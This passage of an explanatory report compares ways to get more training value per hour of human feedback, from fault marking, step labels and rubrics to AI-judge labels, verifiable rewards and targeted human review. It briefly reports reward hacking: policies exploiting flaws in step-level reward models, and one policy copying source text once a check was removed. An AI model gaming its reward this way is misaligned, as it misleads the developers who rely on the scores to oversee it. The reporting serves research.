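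Ranking saves time mainly by reducing reading. Ranking nine outputs can take 19 pairwise decisions, more than the 12.3 comparisons it replaces, but the annotator reads nine outputs instead of about 25. On those figures, ranking is quicker unless a decision takes more than about 2.3 times as long as reading an output.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, timed a similar job. Their annotators took about six minutes to read four answers to a question and give a preference, or a tie, for all six pairs, which is 60 seconds per pair. If the six judgements together were as informative as a ranking of the four answers, each independent comparison took 94 seconds.

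### Marking what is wrong

Wu and colleagues also asked the same annotators to read a single answer and mark three types of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unsupported statements; and missing information. In summary B, an annotator would mark "has shut" and "after complaints from shopkeepers" as false, and note that the ferry is missing. This also took about six minutes per question and paid the same $1.65.

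The team trained a separate reward model for each type of fault. One scores each part of a sentence for relevance, one scores each sentence for accuracy, and one scores the whole answer for completeness. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives each score at the end of the text it applies to. With a single score for the whole answer, training can identify a bad sentence only by drawing on the scores of many other answers.

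Each kind of feedback covered about 2,800 questions and took about 280 hours, and both policies started from the same small language model. In human evaluation, the policy trained on marked faults made fewer factual errors. Its answers were more complete than the other policy's on 19.5% of 200 questions and less complete on 9.5%. They were judged better overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be chance. Marking faults therefore improved the qualities that annotators had marked, without taking them more time, but the experiment doesn't show that people liked the answers better overall.

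Marking faults compares more favourably with writing demonstrations. An answer takes about 15 minutes to write, so the 3,853 written answers in the training set took about 960 hours. The policy trained on marked faults needed about 530 hours of human work, 250 to write 1,000 of those answers and 280 to mark faults, and it made fewer factual errors than a model fine-tuned on all 3,853.

These hours don't include deciding what counts as a fault, which the developer has to do again for each new kind of task. The reward models also conflict with each other. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the policy copied so much from its source passages that its answers became about three-quarters longer.

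### Written corrections

A mark shows where a mistake is, but not how to correct it. In the method that Scheurer and colleagues call imitation learning from language feedback, the annotator writes a comment, such as "The bridge hasn't closed yet. It closes in March." A language model revises the summary using the comment, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the revised summaries.

Fine-tuning on the rewritten summaries worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones, even though those were of higher quality. The researchers suggest that the rewritten summaries were easier for the model to imitate. Combining the method with binary feedback brought a GPT-3 model to roughly human level at summarising.

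The method depends on a model that can follow the comment. In a 2023 test where the feedback asked the model to remove particular words, only models with 175 billion parameters did so accurately. Much smaller models can probably do this now.

Writing a comment probably takes longer than the 61.5 seconds that Scheurer's annotators needed to compare two summaries. If it takes no longer than the 195.5 seconds they needed to write a summary, corrections outperform demonstrations per hour of labelling as well as per example. It is less clear whether corrections outperform comparisons per hour, because annotators could make up to three comparisons in the same time.

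### Labelling each step

Labelling each step of a model's solution can give more information than labelling only the final answer. In one problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The model has to find the numerator. It correctly writes 5x = 2(3x − 7), but then expands this to 5x = 6x − 7 and answers 7 instead of 14. An outcome label records only that the answer is wrong. With step labels, the annotator marks each line as positive, neutral or negative and stops at the first negative one, here the faulty expansion. In a ten-step solution, knowing which step failed adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

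The OpenAI team trained a reward model to predict each step's label, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. If nine steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.2, the solution scores 0.18. The team used the scores only to choose among solutions and did not train a policy on them.

The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly from 100 solutions per question 72.9% of the time, while a reward model trained on outcomes did so 63.8% of the time. Those two models had been trained on different solutions, so the team ran a controlled test in which the large step-level model, instead of people, labelled the training data for smaller reward models. When trained on the same solutions, the smaller models given step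 labels did better than those given outcome labels at every dataset size.

Lightman and colleagues also report a 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency from choosing which solutions to label. Both sides of the comparison used step labels, again from a simulated annotator, so the figure does not measure the advantage of step labels over outcome labels. The selection rule favoured solutions that a reward model scored highly but that reached the wrong answer. When the researchers retrained that reward model as labels came in, the process became unstable and gave no further gain.

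How much extra time step labels take depends on how the solution would otherwise be checked. If a person would have to read it anyway to decide whether it is correct, they already have to look for the first mistake, so recording its position adds little time. In most competition mathematics, though, a program can check the final answer without any human effort. The project collected 1.09 million step labels, of which about 800,000 remained after the team removed quality checks and unfinished work. At an assumed ten seconds per label, all 1.09 million would have taken about 3,000 hours.

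Researchers have since found ways to generate step labels automatically, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). But policies can still over-optimise step-level scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on these scores can exploit flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better.

### Criteria that an expert writes once

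Every label so far applies to particular outputs. With a rubric, an expert instead writes down what a good answer must contain, and a language model acts as judge, checking any number of outputs against the list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combined the checks in one of their methods as

reward = Σ (weight × 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0 if not) / Σ weights

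In another, which did best overall, the judge saw all the criteria and gave a single rating. During training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and one rubric could score them all. If a doctor took an hour to write the criteria, that would be under four minutes per answer, or less if training reused the prompt. But a gap in the rubric affects all 16 scores, so if the doctor forgets to mention dosage, no answer loses points for getting it wrong.

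Gunjal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, and tested them on another 1,000.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
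| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Human-written rubrics added about three points to what the judge achieved with a reference answer. The test probably overstates their benefit, because HealthBench itself grades answers against doctors' criteria. Model-written rubrics did about as well, so a developer who already has good reference answers may not need experts to write rubrics.

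Writing a separate rubric for each of 3,500 prompts would cost about $390,000, at an hour per rubric and $111 an hour. Gunjal's team also tried one generic rubric for all prompts, but it did worse because it missed what each prompt required.

One list of criteria can be enough if the task is narrow. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria, checked the resulting scores against expert grades they had held back, and had a judge model apply the criteria throughout training. Training used 79,000 questions with eight rewrites of each, so the 100 or so expert judgements helped to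 score about 632,000 outputs. Assuming six minutes per judgement, the experts would have spent about ten hours.

Graded criteria help here partly because of how the training algorithm works. It compares each rewrite's score with the average for its group of eight, so it learns nothing when all eight scores are equal. If a rewrite has a 10% chance of passing a pass-or-fail test, all eight get the same result with probability

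0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

In the experiment, scores differed within 44% of groups under the combined reward, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. The share of searches that found an answer in the top three results improved by up to 6%. The experts contributed only part of these gains, because the reward also included a graded score for the search results, which a program computed from known answers. The test questions came from a public collection rather than from Vanguard's customers.

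Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which checking only the final answer would miss.

### A quicker label for robot recordings

Asking annotators an easier question can also yield more information per hour. For towel folding, Mao and colleagues had annotators label progress as forward, back or no change, whereas the older method had them find the exact moment each stage began and ended. In a trial with five annotators, the new labels raised the rate from 100 samples per eight-hour shift to 250, or from 4.8 minutes per sample to 1.9.

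The quicker labels also seem to have been better. With the same method of weighting the recordings, the policy trained using the three-way labels succeeded in 92.3% of attempts, compared with 78.5% using the older ones. The two reward models also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Improving the weighting as well raised the success rate to 99.4%.

The paper's claim about automation doesn't match its own figures. Once trained, the reward model labelled more than 400,000 samples in eight hours, and Mao and colleagues describe this as over 133 times faster than people. The ratios are

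400,000 / 250 = 1,600 for people using the new labels

400,000 / 100 = 4,000 for people using the old ones

400,000 / 3,000 = 133 for Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model

So 133 is the advantage over another machine. The larger ratios may also compare different units. An automated "sample" looks like a single prediction, since the reward model makes 14.1 predictions a second, or about 406,000 in eight hours. A human "sample" may be a whole recording, since nearly two minutes is a long time for a person to spend on one three-way choice. The figure a developer can use is the 2.5 for people.

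### Demonstrations and comparisons together

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a policy early in training almost never does anything worth preferring, so the annotator has to choose between two clips of aimless wandering. A demonstration gets the policy past this stage.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained a policy to imitate an expert player, then improved it using a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons of clips of its play. They generated more comparisons without an annotator by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the policy from before it was trained on feedback, and labelling the expert's as better.

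In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Qbert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations produced better results than 6,800 without. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, helped significantly. But demonstrations made little difference in about half of the nine games and hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven games.

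Ibarz and colleagues say that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed. Their chart of human time counts comparisons, most of them made by a program with access to the game's score, and leaves out the time spent playing. The expert's four games of Beamrider contain 38,665 steps, or about 43 minutes at 15 steps a second. At the 3.6 seconds per comparison in the earlier Atari estimate, 6,800 comparisons take 6.8 hours. If demonstrations of that length halved the number of comparisons, they would save 3.4 hours of labelling but add 43 minutes of play, so the total would fall to 4.1 hours, a saving of 40%.

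Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some annotators had rewarded moves to encourage promising exploration, and the policy got stuck repeating those moves.

### Reusing what earlier tasks taught

A reward model that has learned to judge drawer opening and window closing shouldn't need to start from nothing on doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on comparisons from ten simulated robot tasks before showing it a new one. They used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights ψ that work well after a small amount of further training:

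minimise over ψ: Σ L(ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here L is the usual comparison loss, Dᵢ is the data from task i, and α is the size of the update. The expression in brackets is the set of weights after one update on task i, so the method evaluates ψ by how well the model does after adapting. Each time more comparisons arrived on a new task, the researchers restarted from ψ and adapted the model using all the comparisons so far.

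On six new tasks, the method generally matched an earlier one, PEBBLE, with a twentieth of the comparisons. PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, which would take a person 25 hours at 3.6 seconds each, while a twentieth of them would take 75 minutes. This saving leaves out the comparisons from the ten earlier tasks, which a program made from known rewards. A developer who had to pay people for those would recover the cost only over several new tasks.

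A program also answered the questions about the new tasks, and it could distinguish any two clips. When Hejna and Sadigh asked people instead, many of the pairs the method selected looked identical to them. After the researchers let people skip pairs and added more randomly chosen ones, people could train policies on several simple tasks with about a hundred answers or fewer. Earlier training can also mislead. The pretrained model favoured grasping the door before closing it, when the robot could have just pushed it shut.

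### Gain per hour

Some of these results can be compared by the time people spent, because the researchers timed both kinds of feedback. For others, only the saving in labels is known.

| Method | Compared with | Measured gain | Gain per hour of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking faults | Preferences among four answers | Fewer factual errors, overall quality about equal | Same time, so the gain in accuracy is free |
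| Three-way progress labels | Marking where stages begin and end | 92.3% success against 78.5% | 2.5 times as many samples, with better results |
| Demonstrations plus comparisons | Comparisons alone | About half as many comparisons | Roughly 1.7 times on the Beamrider estimate |
| Selecting solutions for step labels | Labelling solutions at random | 2.6 times fewer labels | Unknown |
| Reward model from earlier tasks | Starting from nothing | 20 times fewer comparisons | Unknown |

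A developer can work out how much slower each label could be before the last two methods stopped saving time. Hejna and Sadigh's method would still save time if people took ten times as long over each pair, not counting the earlier tasks. Lightman's selection rule is designed to pick wrong solutions that look right, and it would save no time if those took 2.6 times as long to check as ordinary ones.

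## Replacing human labels with machine judgements

A developer can also have machines make the judgements, so the number of labels no longer depends on how fast people read. The judgements can come from a language model that chooses between two outputs, a program that checks a final answer, or a second model whose word probabilities serve as a score.

### A judge that applies written principles

AI feedback means a language model's judgements used as training labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an influential early version from Anthropic, people wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", but did not label which answers were harmful.

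Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers a risky request, criticises its own answer using a principle, and rewrites it. Suppose a user asks how to cross the closed Mill Bridge at night. The first answer explains how to climb the barrier. The criticism notes that part of the deck may be missing, and the rewritten answer explains the danger and suggests the ferry. The developer fine-tunes the model on many such rewrites.

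In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a given principle. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and continues with reinforcement learning as usual. Anthropic also used people's comparisons of how helpful the answers were, so the method replaced only part of the human labelling.

Replacing human labels with machine judgements was partly meant to make the objective quicker to change. A company that changes its mind about what counts as harmful can edit a principle and run the judge again instead of commissioning new human comparisons. The principles are also easier for outsiders to inspect than tens of thousands of labellers' individual choices.

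Liu, Shi and Sun describe AI feedback statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that a model does. Whether this works depends on how close the two probabilities are and how much their differences harm training.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested replacing human labels with AI labels, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a language model trained to follow instructions but not trained on preferences. It read the instructions, the source text and two candidate responses, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave probabilities to the tokens "1" and "2". The researchers used these probabilities as the label.

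The order of the summaries affected the judge's choice. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position again in 18% of cases, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A a 70% chance when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label for A is 55%.

One reward model was trained on the AI labels and another on the original human labels. Each was then used to train a separate copy of the same small policy, and people judged the two policies' outputs.

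| Task | Measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Preferred to the supervised model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the supervised model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The supervised model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model. Adjusting for length reduced their win rates against it to 59% and 61%, but the rates remained similar.

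The reward models differed more in quality than the policies did. On new summaries, the one trained on AI labels predicted people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the gap was eight points. The AI labels may have been wrong mainly on close pairs, where both answers were about equally good, or the model trained on human labels may have learned annotators' habits that don't make an answer better.

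Lee and colleagues also report that the judge agreed with annotators on 78% of summaries, compared with 73 to 77% agreement among annotators. The comparison favours the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. Smaller judges did worse, at 73.8% and 62.7%. Even so, people preferred a policy trained on the smallest judge's labels to the supervised model 68% of the time, which fits Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that training still works with many wrong labels.

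The team then dropped the reward model and had the judge score each output from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning:

score = Σ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

where P(i) is the probability that the judge gives to the score i. With the same small judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time. The judge scores whatever the policy is writing now, so there is no set of old labels to go out of date. In return, the developer has to run the judge on every output in training.

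### What a machine label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that a label on a Reddit summary cost $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person. The machine figure comes from

cost = 2 orders × (830 tokens read × $0.00003 + 61 tokens written × $0.00006)

at GPT-4's prices in September 2023, although the judge in the experiment was PaLM 2. It also seems too low. The judge read the prompt once to write its reasoning and again, with the reasoning attached, to choose. Counting both readings brings the cost to about $0.11, so the saving is sixfold rather than more than tenfold.

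The human figure came from Google Cloud's charge per word. On the 2026 figures given earlier, comparing two short summaries costs $0.53 in pay, or about $1.17 with overhead. Prices for language models have changed too, and a judge that writes out long reasoning uses many more tokens. At the 2023 prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each order of the two summaries would raise the model's cost to about $0.29 per comparison. That is still less than a hundredth of the $40.80 estimated earlier for a usable comparison by a specialist, but it saves money only if the model judges as well as the specialist.

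### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can assign the reward without a judge's opinion. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if not. For code, the program runs a set of tests instead.

As in the Vanguard experiment, the training algorithm then usually compares each reward with the average for its group, here the attempts at one problem:

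advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes text like the correct solutions more likely.

A person has to supply the problem and its answer, but the same answer can be used to mark any number of attempts. If a mathematician takes two hours at $111 an hour to write a problem, and the policy attempts it eight times in each of ten passes through the data, the mathematician's time costs $2.78 per attempt. Paying someone at the same rate to spend ten minutes checking each attempt would cost $18.50 per attempt.

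The program checks only what it was written to test. It could look for "eight months", "March" and "ferry" in a summary of the bridge article, but it would then accept the meaningless "Eight months ferry March council shops".

Higher scores after this training also don't prove that the policy learned from the answers. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, cite a 2025 study in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even when the rewards were random or incorrect, but Llama and OLMo models did not. Training may have drawn out mathematics that the Qwen models had already learned. A developer deciding whether to pay for more answer keys should therefore compare them with random rewards on more than one family of models.

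### Scores from a second model's surprise

Without an answer key, a developer can reward the policy for being confident, or use majority voting, which rewards the answer that most of the policy's own attempts agree on. Both rewards depend entirely on the policy's own outputs. If the policy gets a problem wrong in the same way on six attempts out of eight, majority voting rewards the mistake. Voting also needs answers that a program can count as identical, so it doesn't work for summaries.

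Gorbett and Shirazi take the reward from a separate model, the verifier, which nobody asks for an opinion. The verifier reads the policy's response and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself:

reward for token t = log P_verifier(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The paper calls the negative of this quantity cross-model entropy. If the verifier gives "March" a probability of 0.6 in the bridge summary, the token's reward is −0.51. If the policy writes "August" instead and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.01, the reward is −4.6. In one of the paper's examples, a thoughtful answer had an average surprise of 0.6 per token and an empty one had 3.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.03.

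Training then works as it does with checked answers, except that the algorithm compares eight responses position by position. The verifier and the policy may split words into different tokens, so the method divides the verifier's score for a word among the policy's tokens according to how many letters each shares with the word.

The researchers trained policies of about 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts alone. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, the trained policies beat their starting models in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons on 805 test prompts. For one Qwen model, the win rate was 55.8% with a randomly weighted verifier and 70% with the best real one, so part of the gain did not depend on the verifier's learned weights.

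The paper's claim that the method matches training on preference labels is too strong. The new policy won 44% of comparisons against an OLMo model trained with DPO. With 805 prompts the standard error is under 2 points, so it clearly lost. The supervised model that both started from won 40.8% against the same DPO model, so the new method closed about a third of the gap to an even 50%. The two were closer when each was compared with a separate model, which the new policy beat 36.2% of the time and the DPO model beat 37.6% of the time.

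A likely response needn't be a true one. When a user asked for the capital of Australia, a trained policy correctly answered Canberra and then added that it is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. The reward also has an awkward optimum. For a whole response,

average reward = −(entropy of the policy) − KL(policy, verifier)

and the policy that maximises this always writes the verifier's single likeliest response. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge the risk of drifting towards the verifier's style and did not see it happen, but they tested only short training runs. They mention a KL penalty as a safeguard, yet their listed settings put its strength at zero.

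### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

Machines can label the easy pairs and leave the rest to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a project at Microsoft, used this procedure:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and sorts the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.
3. Labels with strong support stay. Where the scores strongly contradict a label, the developer reverses it. People label pairs close to that end of the list, where GPT-4o is most often wrong.
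4. The developer trains a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times, and returns to step 2.

On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With people labelling 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only slightly. With no human labels, five rounds of the loop raised accuracy on the dialogues from 75.0% to 75.7%, so the reward model couldn't correct GPT-4o's labels by itself.

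The team also trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their outputs with those of a supervised model. On dialogues, the policy trained on the mixed labels beat the supervised model 58.1% of the time, while one trained on labels described as fully human beat it 55.7% of the time. On summaries, the win rates were 62.3% and 60.2%.

However, the researchers took the "human" answers in this experiment from existing datasets rather than collecting new ones. Before the test, they trained a reward model on all the labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did this to remove annotators' mistakes, and a policy trained on the reversed labels performed better. But it also replaced inconsistent human choices with ones that a reward model could already predict. Real annotators would supply noisier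 corrections, particularly on the doubtful pairs they would be sent.

The 6% also combines two savings. The loop ran on a random quarter of the pairs, of which people labelled about 24%, and the finished reward model labelled the rest. Based on the trends described earlier, a reward model trained on human labels for a random quarter of the data would lose only about two points of accuracy. A comparison with that baseline would show how much the targeting adds. If the 7% share also applied with real annotators, labelling 93,000 pairs of short summaries would take 111 hours instead of about 1,590, though doubtful pairs probably take longer than average.

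*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* applies the same idea to two models. A fast reward model scores most outputs and passes the uncertain ones to a slower, more expensive language model.

### A small checked set that guides a large one

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people to guide the machine judges as well as to correct them. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and curated 26 million of them for training.

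In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and for code they had a language model run the program. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers tested a reward model on these checked pairs and looked in the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong. If the model gave the right answer a probability of p, they fetched

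k = 8 if p is at most 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

so a pair it answered correctly with 70% confidence brought in three new ones. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs.

The second stage used no people. A pair stayed if the reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair, again guided by the checked examples.

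The best model trained only on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 over seven tests. The best earlier open model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Quantity alone was not enough, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an earlier version of the dataset did not improve on the starting model.

The team compared ways of curating one batch to find out what people contributed. Language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone.

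In a separate test, the annotators' tools and instructions made a large difference. People who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, hardly more than the machines had. With notes on what to look for, they raised it by 1.1 points, and with the full procedure by 3.2. The three groups of pairs started up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance. A hurried human label may be worth little more than a machine's, and a careful one takes more work than the times in the earlier tables suggest.

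| Scheme | Human share of labels | Baseline | Were the human labels real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | None | Human labels on all pairs | Yes, and people judged the results |
| Xu and colleagues | 6 to 7% | "Human" labels on all pairs | Existing labels, with 20 to 25% reversed by a reward model |
| Liu and colleagues | At most about 4% | No curation, or language models alone | Yes, with search and AI tools |

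The 4% is an upper limit because it assumes that people checked all million pairs from the first stage. Many of the public pairs also came with human labels that somebody else had paid for.

### Biases and shared mistakes

Lee and colleagues warn that an AI judge's biases can pass into its labels, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify those biases. More labels from the same judge only reinforce the bias, whereas recruiting different people can average out some of their differences.

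Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't have that effect. When Lee and colleagues had their judge reason through each pair 16 times and averaged the results, its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

A small human sample can measure a judge's bias and remove it. Liu, Shi and Sun point to recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few human ones and proves when this recovers people's preferences. A simple case shows how much such a mixture can save. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two summaries. People label some pairs, and the judge labels the same pairs and an unlimited number of others. The developer then uses the judge's labels only to reduce the random error in the human average. At best, each human label counts for

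1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. If both choose the shorter summary about half the time, ρ is twice their rate of agreement minus one.

| Judge's agreement with people | Worth of each human label |
|---|---|
| 78% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

For a developer who insists on an unbiased answer, even unlimited labels from a judge that agrees with people 78% of the time, as Lee's did, help only about as much as having 50% more human labels. Lee's policies needed no human preference labels because the researchers accepted the judge's preferences without correcting them. On those tasks, human evaluators were as happy with the results as with those of policies trained on human labels.

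Errors are harder to notice when the judge and the policy share them. If both learned from the same mistaken web pages that the Mill Bridge closes in May, the judge will reward the wrong date. Using a judge from another company helps somewhat. Gorbett and Shirazi's small Qwen policy improved less with itself as verifier (a 63% win rate against its starting point) than with a Gemma model (70%), but the Gemma model was also much larger. Models from different companies are still trained on much of the same web text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who checked the council's notice.

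### Where the judges got their judgement

All of these judges depend on human labour. The judge used by Lee and colleagues had been trained to follow instructions, and so had the verifier that Gorbett and Shirazi's "label-free" method relies on. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Whoever trained the judge has already paid for the human work, so later users pay only to run the judge.

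Replacing human labels with machine judgements is worthwhile for short summaries, which many models judge well, but not for a skill that no existing model can judge. Liu and colleagues did not get satisfactory results from automatic curation alone, though they couldn't afford to use the latest reasoning models as judges. Stronger judges should make machine labels good enough for more tasks, but people will still have to establish which ones.

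An AI judge can score answers that no program can verify, such as advice to a grieving person, and according to Lambert, developers now use such judges with rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to these subjects. But when people want different things, the judge picks one answer to a question that has no single right one. Liu and colleagues concede that their strict guidelines make labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. Lee and colleagues believe that carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where mistakes can seriously hurt people.

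### The work that people still do

Machine judgement shifts human work to tasks where each hour affects more training. People must write the principles and read the model's answers to check whether they have the intended effect. Experts write problems, answer keys and tests for code. Annotators check the examples that guide a machine judge.

People also have to test the finished policy, because an AI judge's own ratings can't expose its bias. To compare policies trained on AI and human labels, Lee and colleagues collected about 18,000 human ratings, with three people assessing each set of responses. A developer who avoids collecting 90,000 human labels for training may still need several thousand human judgements to test each new version of the model.

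Total spending on people can therefore rise while each behaviour needs fewer labels:

spending = behaviours × human labels per behaviour × price per label

Suppose a developer trains 10 behaviours with 20,000 ordinary labels each. At the $11.40 estimated earlier for a usable ten-minute comparison, that costs $2.3 million. Machine judges then cut the need to 1,000 human labels per behaviour, so the developer takes on 200 specialised behaviours it couldn't afford before. The human labels still needed must come from experts and cost $40.80 each. Although each behaviour needs a twentieth of the labels, the developer again buys 200,000 in total, and they cost $8.2 million, about three and a half times as much.

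These quantities are invented, and spending would fall if the developer stopped at 20 behaviours. Vendors' revenue growth in 2026 fits the first pattern, but that revenue covers more than preference labels, so it can't show how many of those labels machines have replaced.
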